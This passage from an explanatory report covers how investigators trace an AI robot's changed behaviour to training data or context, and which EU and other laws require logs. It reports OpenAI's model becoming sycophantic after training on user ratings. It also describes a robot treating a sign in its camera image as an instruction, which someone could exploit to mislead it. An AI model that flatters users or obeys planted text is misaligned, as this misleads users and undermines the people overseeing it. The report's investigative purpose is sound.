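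OpenAI had run a stronger test before the release. It gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their responses with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Other evaluations also looked good, though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The comparison was well designed to detect whether people preferred the new version, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy.

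The release almost certainly made the model more sycophantic, given how soon so many users noticed. OpenAI had changed the standing instructions the night before the rollback, which weakens the rollback as evidence because the post gives no measurements that would separate the two effects.

It is much less certain which changes in the update were responsible. The update combined several, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It particularly suspected a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the new reward may have weakened the one that had kept sycophancy in check. That would be the same pattern as in the hospital's table of 3, 4, 5 and 22 close passes. To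 confirm it, OpenAI would have had to train versions with and without each change, and its post reports no such experiment.

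## Tracing the change to training data or to an instruction

The invented experiment with the hospital robot implicated the new weights and the higher speed setting together. Anyone can see what changed in the speed setting, which is a single number, but nobody can read the weights this way. The supplier's software adjusted them to imitate thousands of demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing a task correctly, usually under human control. To learn what in the new weights led to the close passes, an investigator has to find out which demonstrations the behaviour came from. Instructions are easier to trace because she can delete one and run the decision again.

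### Leaving one demonstration out

Data attribution estimates which training examples a model's behaviour depends on. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, a study of robots that learn from demonstrations, start from a counterfactual definition. The effect of leaving out an example *z* is

*f*(*ẑ*; *θ* without *z*) − *f*(*ẑ*; *θ*),

where *θ* stands for the weights that training produces, *ẑ* for a test situation and *f* for whatever the investigator measures in it, such as the passing distance. Computing this directly for 4,000 demonstrations would take 4,000 new trainings.

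An influence function estimates the effect without retraining. It asks how *f* would change if *z* counted for very slightly more in training:

Ψ(*ẑ*, *z*) = −∇*f*(*ẑ*; *θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*).

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The loss *ℓ* measures how far the model's output is from the demonstrated movement, and ∇*ℓ* lists how much the loss would grow if each weight increased a little. *H* describes how steeply the average loss over all examples curves upwards as the weights move. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, therefore shrinks weight changes that would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights to reduce the loss. ∇*f* converts the shift in the weights into a change in the measured behaviour. With *n* examples, leaving out *z* changes *f* by about −Ψ/*n*.

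An imaginary policy has a single weight, its passing distance, and is trained on ten demonstrations, nine at 1 m and one at 0.4 m. If the loss is the squared difference, the trained weight is the average, 0.94 m. For the close demonstration, ∇*ℓ* = 2 × (0.94 − 0.4) = 1.08, *H* = 2 and ∇*f* = 1, so Ψ = −0.54. Leaving that demonstration out would increase the passing distance by an estimated 0.054 m, compared with a true increase of 0.06 m.

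A robot's task takes many steps, so Agia and colleagues had to connect a demonstration to the outcome of a whole run. They let the policy perform the task *m* times and give each run a result *R* of 1 for success or −1 for failure. The score of a demonstration is then

(1/*m*) Σ (*R*/*T*) Σ Σ Ψ,

where *T* is the number of steps, the outer sum covers the runs, and the inner sums cover every pair of a step in the run and a step in the demonstration. Here Ψ estimates how much the demonstrated step raised the probability of the action that the robot took. A demonstration that made the actions in failed runs more likely gets a low score.

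They tested this on three simulated tasks with 300 demonstrations each and three real robot-arm tasks with 120 to 160 each. To check the scores, they retrained policies on the demonstrations the method selected. Two of the real tasks resemble an accident investigation. In one, the arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle, and two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin while the rest lifted it. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. Using the scores, the researchers traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and policies retrained on the selected data succeeded in 84–88% of runs.

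In the other task, the arm had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls appeared more often with a white background, so the policy often pulled horizontally when the background was white, even if a book lay on top, and the top book fell. The policy succeeded in 44% of 25 runs. After Agia and colleagues removed demonstrations with low scores, success rose to 84%. An earlier method, which compares the situations in successful and failed runs, had identified the stacked book as the cause instead of the background.

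### Learning from many retrained policies

A different approach trains many policies, each on a random part of the data, and looks for the examples whose presence goes with better or worse results. Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues (2025), in *DataMIL*, adapted this to robots. They give every example *zᵢ* a score *τᵢ* and predict the performance of a policy trained on a subset *D*′ by adding up the scores of the examples in it:

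predicted performance = Σ *τᵢ*, over all *zᵢ* in *D*′.

They choose the scores that minimise the squared difference between predicted and measured performance over all the trained policies. The result is called a datamodel. On 50 simulated tasks, Dass and colleagues trained policies on the highest-scoring 10% of a mixture of expert demonstrations and poor attempts. These policies beat those trained using the best earlier selection method by 10%.

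Retraining larger policies this often would take too much compute, so the researchers instead calculated how a small change in each example's weight would carry through the steps of training. They also replaced test runs with a measure that is easier to compute, the policy's loss on held-out demonstrations. They used this method to select data for ten simulated tasks from 4,500 demonstrations, and for real robots from up to 24 public datasets. It still took several times as much compute as training once on all the data.

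The highest- and lowest-scoring examples often looked alike, probably because similar scenes can be paired with different movements. An investigator watching the recordings could therefore easily miss a harmful demonstration. Scores for single examples were also noisy because the policy sees each one only a few times in training, so Dass and colleagues scored short sequences or whole demonstrations instead.

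### Cost and errors in large models

For a model with a billion weights, *H* would have a billion times a billion entries. Practical methods first compress each list of gradients, but this can still be slow. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the conventional calculation for a large VLA at about 8,055 GPU-hours, or 11 months on one graphics chip. Its approximation took 25.7 GPU-hours. The data consisted of 2,500 demonstrations of 50 simulated tasks. A policy trained on the half that the method kept did about as well as one trained on all the data, with 43.36% success against 43.42% in ordinary scenes and 17.30% against 15.44% in randomly altered ones.

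They also tested six tasks on a real robot, with 720 demonstrations. The robot succeeded in 60.0% of runs when trained on all the demonstrations, 68.0% after the method removed a third of them, and 50.0% after a third were removed at random. Each figure comes from 150 runs, so the improvement from 60% to 68% could be chance, but the difference between 68% and 50% probably isn't.

Retraining of this kind tests whether a ranking is useful overall, and it can succeed even if many individual scores are wrong. Errors are likely because the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, and large networks often don't reach one. Training also involves chance, so two policies trained on identical data can differ by more than the effect of one demonstration.

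Adding up scores gives a less accurate estimate when many examples are removed together. If four of the ten demonstrations in the one-weight example were at 0.4 m, the policy would pass at 0.76 m. The influence function predicts that removing all four would add 0.144 m to that distance, but the actual increase would be 0.24 m. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that their selection ignores such interactions.

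*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) includes a direct comparison on one behaviour. The researchers found a pattern in the internal activity of π0.5, a widely used VLA, that appears when the robot recovers from a missed grasp. They located the moments in DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations, that set off this pattern, and fine-tuned a new policy that did not learn from them. These moments made up 1.38% of the training material. To test recovery, a person closed the gripper just before a grasp and timed how long the robot took to open it again:

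| Training material left out | Average time to reopen |
|---|---|
| None | 3.13 s |
| Random selection | 4.34 s |
| Selection by influence scores | 5.74 s |
| Selection by internal pattern | 12.93 s |

The new policy still completed all 20 undisturbed trials, so the change was fairly specific. Influence scores did little better than random selection, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to use them to trace a particular behaviour. But the evidence is thin. The table averages 15 trials per method, while the paper's text gives 1.89 seconds for the unmodified policy and 14.25 seconds for the new one, from five trials.

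### The warehouse demonstrations

Suppose the supplier fine-tuned the hospital robot's new weights on 4,000 demonstrations, 3,400 from hospital corridors and 600 from warehouses. In the corridors, robots drove at 1.0 m/s and kept about 1 m from people. In the warehouses, they drove at 1.4 m/s, and passing at 0.4 m was normal. A policy could learn from this mixture that fast driving goes with close passing, much as the robot arm learned to connect a white background with a horizontal pull. This would explain why the close passes happened only with both the new weights and the higher speed setting.

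The scores depend on the choice of *f*. If a run counts as a success whenever the samples arrive, the warehouse demonstrations may well get high scores, because they helped the robot deliver quickly. The investigator should instead count every run in which the robot comes within 0.5 m of someone as a failure. To trace only the pass at 7:14, she can set *f* to the probability that the new weights give to the logged movement.

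Suppose that 83 of the 100 demonstrations that contributed most to close passes come from warehouses, although warehouses supplied only 15% of the data. This is a strong lead, but the scores are estimates, so the supplier should confirm it by retraining. In the invented results below, the supplier trains each version three times, because of chance in training, and tests it in 200 runs at 1.4 m/s:

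| Fine-tuning data | Close passes in 200 runs |
|---|---|
| All 4,000 demonstrations | 22, 19, 25 |
| Without the 600 from warehouses | 5, 7, 4 |
| Without 600 random ones from hospitals | 23, 26, 20 |

The last row shows that shrinking the dataset does not by itself reduce the close passes. The three rows are good evidence that the warehouse demonstrations caused most of them, but they do not show which feature of those demonstrations was responsible. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) makes the same point about models that process images and text, where ordinary attribution can identify an influential example but not how it influenced the model. To test whether speed was responsible, the supplier could record new warehouse demonstrations at 1.0 m/s and train on those.

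A self-report trained into the model might mention closer passing, but it could not identify the recordings. For that, the supplier needs dataset records:

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Identifier and hash of each demonstration | Finding the recording behind a score and confirming that nobody has altered it |
| Place, date, robot and operator | Separating warehouse recordings from hospital ones |
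| Contents of each dataset version | Finding what corridor-runs-14 added to corridor-runs-13 |
| Filtering, and how often training used each recording | Rebuilding the mixture that the model actually learned from |
| Starting model, training code, settings and random seed | Repeating the training |
| Owner and terms of use | Establishing who may examine the recording |

The place where a demonstration was recorded is hard to recover later unless someone notes it at the time, which is easy to do. Without that note, the investigator might not notice what the 100 suspicious demonstrations have in common.

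### Removing one item from the context

A model's context is everything it receives before it answers, including standing instructions, stored memories, retrieved documents, spoken commands and images. If the log identifies the model and contains the complete context, an investigator can recreate the decision, then remove one item from the context and run the model again. As in the tests of whole updates, she should first run the model many times with the unaltered context, and also remove an irrelevant item as a control.

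Hagar demonstrated this kind of test on AI agents that answer questions about an election. The software logs the full context before each call to the model and lets a researcher change one memory, instruction or tool while everything else stays fixed. Six models answered five questions under ten conditions, ten times each, for a total of 3,000 trials. Adding a memory that the user likes to read a particular publisher increased the share of answers that cited that publisher in their first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. A placebo memory that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk had no detectable effect.

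The effect of a memory can depend heavily on the model. A memory that the user distrusts mainstream media raised the share of Claude Opus 5.5's answers that cited a misleading article from 24% to 54%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share fell from 26% to 20%, which could be chance. An investigator therefore has to rerun a decision on the same model version, since the memory may not affect a different one. Both models ran as text agents, but the same test would work on the language model that plans a robot's route.

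Suppose the hospital robot one afternoon leaves its usual corridor and cuts through a crowded waiting room. Its context contained the nurse's "hurry" as a stored preference, an intranet notice about a broken lift, and camera images. In one image, a paper sign on a door reads "Deliveries through the waiting room today". Somebody had put it up for human couriers. The investigator reruns the choice of route 100 times with each version of the context:

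| Context | Chose the waiting room |
|---|---|
| Complete, as logged | 94 |
| Without "hurry" | 91 |
| Without the lift notice | 95 |
| With the sign blanked out | 8 |
| With an equal area of bare wall blanked out | 93 |

The robot followed the sign. As with updates, if two items had each been enough, she would have had to remove both.

The moment she chooses to rerun matters. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) tested AI agents that revise a robot's program after it fails. In a tool-hanging task, an agent that received feedback only on whole attempts kept attributing its failures to the final reaching movement, and its program succeeded in only 7% of new trials. Information about intermediate steps made it easier to find the faulty decision. When the error was visible in the final scene, such as a syringe lying outside its container,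 feedback on whole attempts was enough for 90% success.

The hospital robot may have read the sign at 15:08 and entered the waiting room at 15:12, when the sign was no longer in view. Rerunning the 15:12 decision without the sign would then change nothing, because the robot's own plan would also contain the instruction "go through the waiting room". The log should therefore record where each item in the context came from, so that the investigator can remove both the sign and everything the robot derived from it.

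Single words can also be tested. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) replaced verbs and nouns in the instructions of two VLAs and estimated the effect on the models' output. In π0.5, changing the verb had slightly more effect than changing the noun, especially when the new noun named an object that was not in view. If a robot largely ignores a word, removing it will make little or no difference, even if the speaker thought it was decisive.

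### Signs and speech as instructions

A VLA converts both the camera image and the spoken command into lists of numbers and processes them in one network. Training can teach it to give commands priority, but this basic design doesn't guarantee that it won't treat a sentence written in the image as a command. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* found that words for containers and pictures of containers activate the same internal pattern in π0.5. This finding concerned pictures of objects rather than writing, but it illustrates how closely the model connects images with words.

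The same problem arises with a loudspeaker announcement, a conversation near the robot or a web page it retrieves. Most such messages are innocent, like the couriers' sign, but somebody could place one to mislead the robot. The removal test works in both cases, but it cannot show what the author intended. A sign becomes an update only if the robot stores the sentence and follows it later, as with the nurse's "hurry".

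To trace an instruction that the robot saw or heard, the log has to contain the images and sounds that the model received, or at least an exact transcript of any words in them. A list of perceived objects could leave out a sign that carried the instruction, and privacy software could blur it. For retrieved text, the log has to include a copy of the words as well as the address, because somebody may have edited the page since then.

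### When tracing fails

Sometimes no small group of demonstrations is responsible. In one simulated task in the CUPID study, removing almost any demonstration lowered success, whereas in another about 15% of the data was enough. If close passing came from slight tendencies in thousands of recordings, every score would be small and mostly noise. The cause can also involve several parts of the robot. Yang and colleagues describe a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian after its perception software got the situation wrong and its planner made it pull over instead of staying still. Tracing the training data of either part alone would not fully explain what happened.

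The relevant data may also lie outside the fine-tuning set. Xu and colleagues caution that their estimates may not carry over to pretraining, the earlier and much broader training of the base model. If the robot already tended to pass close before fine-tuning, the supplier could find the demonstrations that strengthened the tendency but not the data it came from.

Missing dataset versions are a more ordinary obstacle. If the supplier overwrote corridor-runs-14 with a later version and kept no backup, nobody can repeat the training exactly, even if the update record contains the dataset's hash.

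Another company may own the recordings. The warehouse operator might have let the supplier train on them but not show them to a hospital, and they may also contain images of the operator's workers. In that case, the supplier could compute the scores itself and share only identifiers, places and speeds. The hospital would have to trust the calculation unless an independent expert repeated it under a confidentiality agreement.

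Deleted memories cause the same difficulty for removal tests. If the robot erased the nurse's preference after the shift, or condensed it into a summary, an investigator can rebuild the exact context only from a copy in the log. Without one, the investigator could ask the nurse what she said and test that wording. But a different wording might produce a different route, so the result might not apply to the original decision.

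## What the law requires to be logged, kept and disclosed

Whether an investigator can still find the old dataset, the erased preference or the log of the 7:14 pass often depends on whether a law obliged somebody to keep it. The European Union has detailed rules for this, but in December 2026 few of them apply to a delivery robot already at work in a hospital. Most take effect later, or cover only robots that companies sell after a certain date:

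| EU law | What it adds | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Data Act | Users' access to the data their machines generate | 12 September 2025 |
| Product Liability Directive | Disclosure of evidence in court | 9 December 2026, for products sold after that date |
| Machinery Regulation | Evidence of software changes; two safety logs | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as recruitment | Event logs and incident reports | 2 December 2027 |
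| Cyber Resilience Act | A security log | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | Event logs and incident reports | 2 August 2028 |
| Extra machinery rules for high-risk AI | Equivalents of the AI Act's duties | 2 August 2028 at the latest |

### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires logging only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Its *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise when the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially, and help the provider and the deployer monitor it. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. The article sets no minimum contents for a robot's log, so the provider would decide whether to include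 passing distances.

In Article 19, the European Union (2024) requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, to the national authority. It would not have to report passes at 0.4 m that hurt nobody. The provider normally has 15 days from learning of the incident, or ten if somebody died. Until it has informed the authority, it may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later evaluation of the causes. It would therefore have to inform the authority before testing its suspicions with a rollback.

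In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to the dates in the table. It also moved machinery, which includes most robots, to a list of products that the AI Act hardly regulates directly. For high-risk AI in a machine, only Articles 6(1), 60a and 102 to 112 now apply. These cover classification, testing in real conditions and changes to other laws, but not the logging duties. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an explanation by the French occupational safety body EUROGIP, describes the practical effect as excluding the AI Act's technical obligations.

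Those obligations are supposed to return through machinery law. The Omnibus requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including automatic logging, and its articles on quality management, providers' retention of logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Article 26 is not among those articles, so the Commission does not have to carry over the deployer's six-month duty to keep logs, although a hospital may hold the only copy of some logs. The Omnibus left medical devices, including surgical robots, on the original list, so deployers of surgical robots do have that duty.

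The hospital's delivery robot may not be high-risk. AI in a machine counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component or the machine itself, and if the machine needs an assessment by an independent body. The Omnibus doesn't count AI that serves only efficiency or convenience as a safety component, but it does count any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A policy that steers a heavy robot past patients seems to qualify. The second condition is harder to meet. The relevant category of machines that always need an independent assessment covers those with safety functions whose behaviour is "self-evolving" and based on machine learning. The robot is probably not high-risk if ordinary code in a safety controller keeps it 1 m from people, but it might be if only the learned policy keeps that distance.

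### What the Machinery Regulation requires a robot to record

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, contains the logging rules that will affect most robots. It replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January, according to IBF Solutions, a company that advises manufacturers on machine safety). The rules apply to machines placed on the market from that date, so the hospital's current robot would come under them only after a substantial modification.

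The record-keeping duties are in Annex III, which sets design requirements:

| What the robot must do | Section | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the installed software that it needs to operate safely, in an easily accessible form | 1.1.9 | At all times |
| Collect evidence of any intervention in the software, legitimate or not, and of any change to the installed software or its configuration | 1.1.9 | No period stated |
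| Keep a log of data about interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after sale | 1.2.1 | Five years after the upload |
| If it is self-evolving, record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems | 1.2.1 | One year after collection |

On its plain wording, the duty to collect evidence covers both the hospital robot's new weights and its new speed setting. But the evidence need not include who made or approved a change, so a robot could comply with much less than a full update record. It is unclear how the five-year period applies to the technician's change, because the period runs from an upload and changing a speed on a service screen uploads nothing. A cautious manufacturer would keep evidence of every change for five years.

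The five-year and one-year records are only for showing a national authority, on reasoned request, that the machine meets the requirements. The Regulation gives neither the hospital nor an injured nurse a right to see them. Manufacturers must also keep their technical documentation for ten years and, where relevant, show authorities the source code or programming logic. The Regulation defines source code as understandable to humans, which weights are not. An authority could still ask for the programming logic, but whether this includes weights is debatable.

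The law requires some changes to be prevented, not just logged. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. The design must prevent the machine and its operators, including people who adjust and maintain it, from altering settings or rules where this could create a hazard. If raising a robot's top speed makes it dangerous, a robot that lets a technician do so does not comply, even if it logs the change perfectly. A robot that turns a nurse's remark into a standing rule with the same effect does not comply either.

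The Regulation also contains a modest duty to explain. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must tell its operators in a comprehensible way "what it is going to do and why". This covers planned actions, so a robot does not have to explain a close pass afterwards. A comprehensible explanation can also be unfaithful, so a robot whose written reasons have no effect on its movements, like the arm that did equally well with gibberish, might comply.

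From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require most products that connect to a network to keep a security log of relevant internal activity, including access to data and functions and changes to them. Users can opt out. The log could record the technician's login, unless the hospital has switched it off.

### Updates that are not "safety software"

The Machinery Regulation does not define "safety software", but it defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. Safety software is most naturally read as software that performs such functions. In the hospital robot, this would include the safety controller's code and any camera software the controller relies on, but not music, the language model, standing instructions or stored preferences. A new model on a provider's server would also fall outside the version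 log, because nobody uploads anything to the robot.

Policy weights are difficult to classify. If the safety controller enforces the 1 m distance, the policy only proposes routes and its weights are probably not safety software. If only the policy keeps the robot away from people, its weights serve a safety function and ought to count. A manufacturer could still object that it designed the policy to deliver samples, not to protect people. The hospital robot's old distance may have been an unplanned behaviour of this kind. The robot would then have evidence that its weights changed, but the five-year log of safety software might not include them.

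### When an update becomes a substantial modification

Anyone who makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties, including the duty to assess the changed machine. The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation define "substantial modification" differently. Under the AI Act, a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider specified in advance for a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications.

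The European Union's Machinery Regulation sets a stricter test. The change must be one the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and it must create a hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either guards or protective devices that involve modifying the existing safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. New weights might meet this test if the robot then needed an additional distance sensor, connected to its safety controller, to pass people safely. Changing a speed setting within the manufacturer's allowed range would not meet it.

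Both definitions depend on what the manufacturer planned, but neither specifies how precisely the manufacturer has to describe a future update. If a sentence about "regular model improvements" is enough, almost no new weights will count as a substantial modification. US practice for medical devices is stricter. A manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future changes to an AI device, but the plan has to describe the changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what effects they may have. A similar plan for the hospital robot could allow new weights as long as tests confirm that the robot still keeps 1 m from people. An update that reduced this distance to 0.4 m would then clearly fall outside the plan.

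### Who can obtain the records

The hospital's best legal route to the robot's data is the Data Act. The user of a connected machine, including a business that owns or leases it, may demand free access to the data the machine generates from whoever holds them. The user can also have the data sent to someone else, such as an independent investigator. But the right covers only readily available data, so it does not oblige anyone to record more. It also excludes information that a company has derived from the raw data with substantial effort. The right would probably cover motor positions and camera images, but it is less clear whether it covers the paths proposed by the policy.

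People the robot filmed can request a copy of their personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation. The same law requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. A hospital therefore needs a reason for each retention period, and the possibility of an accident does not justify keeping every image for years.

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, is more useful to an injured person. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones. Under the new directive, software counts as a product, even if it runs on a remote server. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including an update,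 or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Another company's update counts as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised or consented to it.

Suppose a robot sold in 2027 passes too close to a nurse and breaks her wrist. Article 9 allows the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has if the nurse presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require the defendant to present the material in an easily understandable form. If the defendant is the supplier of the weights and it withholds its update record, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The nurse still has to prove her injury and its connection to the defect. The court also presumes that connection if the injury is typical of such a defect, or if technical complexity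 makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the connection is likely. The supplier can rebut each presumption.

A supplier that never kept a log has nothing to disclose, but the directive partly prevents it from benefiting. A court also presumes a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements that protect against the risk in question, and the directive's preamble applies this to products that lack legally required logging. The Machinery Regulation will impose such requirements from January 2027. If the hospital holds the log, national procedural law determines whether it has to hand it over, because Article 9 covers only the defendant's evidence.

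Claims can also outlast the records. An injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and the right to compensation usually expires ten years after the product went on the market. A log deleted after six months may be gone before a lawyer asks for it. A hospital should therefore copy the relevant records to a safe place as soon as anyone reports an injury.

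### What carmakers already have to do

Rules for cars are more advanced. UN Regulation No. 156, the source of the software identification numbers, requires carmakers to document each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether it affects an approval, and that it passed its tests. The car's user must be told the purpose and any changed functions before the update, and whether it succeeded afterwards. Under an equivalent rule for robots, the hospital would have known about the new weights before staff noticed the close passes.

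Under UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, it must be possible to identify the software version present at the time of each event that the car's data storage system records, such as a handover to the driver. The draft standard for the ethical black box has no such requirement. Germany's Road Traffic Act sensibly requires data from automated cars to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. If the same rule covered robots, the longer period would apply only if someone recognised that an accident had happened.

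The United States relies more on crash reports. The road safety regulator's 2021 standing order requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving or advanced driver assistance system was in use within the preceding 30 seconds. The 2025 version of the order gives them five days to report the most serious crashes. The report includes the software version, but companies can claim this is confidential business information. If they do, outsiders cannot compare crashes before and after an update.

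### Robots outside the EU, and international standards

No general federal law in the United States requires a delivery robot to log its movements or updates. Employers must record work-related injuries and keep those records for five years, but the records describe the injury, not the robot's software. Companies therefore depend on their contracts. *The AI-Driven Evolution of Robotics* (2026), a guide from the US law firm Seyfarth, recommends that customers have the right to audit robot vendors and that service agreements cover model updates. It also advises customers to require vendors to disclose the subcontractors that process customer data, including cloud providers, and to get the customer's written consent before changing them. A hospital could use such a clause to learn of a new model provider, but it would need another clause to learn of a new model from the same provider.

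British machinery law still follows the EU's 2006 directive and has no equivalent of the new software logs. British employers must keep records of reportable workplace injuries for three years. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. These logs could help date a download but would not contain passing distances. China's new codes for humanoid robots identify the machine but not its software version.

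Technical standards could specify log contents that the AI Act leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970, a draft international standard on AI system logging, reached a formal vote by national standards bodies in 2025. It describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, and is meant for use with a risk management system. Because it covers AI systems in general, a robot's manufacturer would still have to decide whether a close pass is an event worth recording. The European Union cites delays in standards as one reason for postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems.

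Scientists and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 included auditability among ten non-binding principles for managing the risks of AI agents. They listed it separately from traceable identity and legibility. This makes sense for robots, because a robot may have a registered identity and give a clear explanation but still have no records that an outsider can check. The group also concluded that no single developer, deployer or cloud provider can ensure that agents are reliable.

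### Auditing a robot that cleans hospital ventilation

*Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act* (Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt, 2026) applies the law to a real machine, a robot used to clean ventilation systems in EU hospitals. A policy trained through reinforcement learning controls the robot's movements. The paper translates duties such as risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale into concrete audit criteria for each stage of the robot's life.

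They found that auditing helped with compliance and improved the system if it began early in development. But existing audit methods, which mostly come from work on AI without a body, were insufficient. A robot's developers produce much of their evidence in simulation, and good results there do not guarantee safety in a real duct. The audit also had to handle a policy that nobody can read and responsibilities spread across several organisations.

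The study is good evidence that such an audit is feasible, but weaker evidence that its verdict is right, because the researchers tried their own framework on only one use case. Under the Omnibus, many of the AI Act duties they translated will apply to a cleaning robot only through machinery law. Their warning about simulation applies equally to updates. If a supplier tests new weights only in a simulator, the original audit on the real robot is no evidence that the new version is safe.

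### The hospital robot's three changes

In December 2026, none of these EU laws requires anyone to record the new weights, the speed setting or the nurse's "hurry". The table shows what would change for a robot first sold after the Machinery Regulation applies. The manufacturer always has the duty to build in the recording, but in practice it would need the model supplier's cooperation. The hospital has no duty under the Regulation to keep any of these records. The last column assumes that the robot counts as high-risk and that the Commission adopts the AI Act's six-month minimum for the logs under the manufacturer's control.

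| Event | December 2026 | From 20 January 2027 | Added by 2 August 2028, if high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier installs new weights | No duty | Evidence of the change; five years if the weights are safety software, otherwise no clear period | Event log, if the change is relevant to risk; six months |
| Technician raises the speed | No duty | Evidence of the configuration change; five years on a broad reading | Event log, if the change is relevant to risk; six months |
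| Nurse says "hurry" for one delivery | No duty | No duty | Event log, if the manufacturer includes commands; six months |
| Robot stores "hurry" as a preference | No duty | Evidence, if a preference counts as configuration; no clear period | Event log, if the change is relevant to risk; six months |
| Robot passes people at 0.4 m | No duty | Data on safety-related decisions, if the robot is self-evolving; one year | Event log, if the pass is relevant to risk; six months |

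## Who answers for the change

The law can require a company to keep a log, but somebody still has to answer for what the log contains. That means explaining what happened, taking further questions, accepting other people's judgement and bearing the consequences, such as paying compensation or losing a licence. The hospital robot's statement "I received an update last night" is at most an explanation.

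The robot can explain its behaviour but cannot be held liable for it, because it owns nothing and has no legal standing. It cannot compensate an injured nurse, and no court can fine it. The hospital can switch it off or restore its old weights, but these repairs may protect other people without making anyone answer to the nurse. After a rollback, the network that produced the explanation may no longer be running.

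### The responsibility gap

If the robot cannot answer for the close passes, a person or an organisation has to, but there is a well-known argument that this can be unjust. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator because it describes what the machine will do. This applies even to a candle, whose "manual" is common knowledge. Somebody who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because a user could not expect that.

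Machines that learn in use upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that learns by trial and error that galloping saves battery power. It gallops through a flat and injures a child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop and could not have predicted it, and the parents only switched on a toy. If nobody had enough control, blaming anyone would be unfair, and this is the responsibility gap. Matthias does not think society can avoid the gap by giving up learning machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work. Good statistics do not help either, because a manufacturer may know that 97% of its lifts run almost optimally and still be unable to predict what one of them will do on a particular morning.

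The hospital robot only partly fits the argument. Nobody can read its weights, which is one of Matthias's reasons for saying that programmers lose control. But the robot learned to pass people closely before release, when the supplier trained it on recordings the supplier had chosen, rather than while it worked. Even if the supplier could not predict this behaviour by reading the weights, it could have discovered it by measuring passing distances before releasing them. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without adequate warnings, but treats this as a separate point. For updates it seems to be the main point, because someone decides to release each update.

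Another reply is that compensation doesn't have to depend on fault. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for the harm a defect causes even if it was careful. Insurance can spread the cost further, as Matthias himself notes. These arrangements compensate an injured person but don't explain what happened or identify anyone who should have acted differently. A third group of critics argues that whoever uses a machine for their own ends accepts responsibility in advance. That is a good reason for a hospital to compensate someone its robot injures, but a weaker reason to blame the hospital for a fault it could not have found.

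Better records can remove the part of the gap that comes from ignorance. If the update record names the manager who approved the weights and lists the tests she relied on, others can judge whether she should have asked about passing distance. But records cannot give anyone control they lacked at the time. If the supplier tested thoroughly and the robot still passed close in a situation nobody could reasonably have foreseen, a complete record would confirm that the gap is real.

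### Blame on the nearest person

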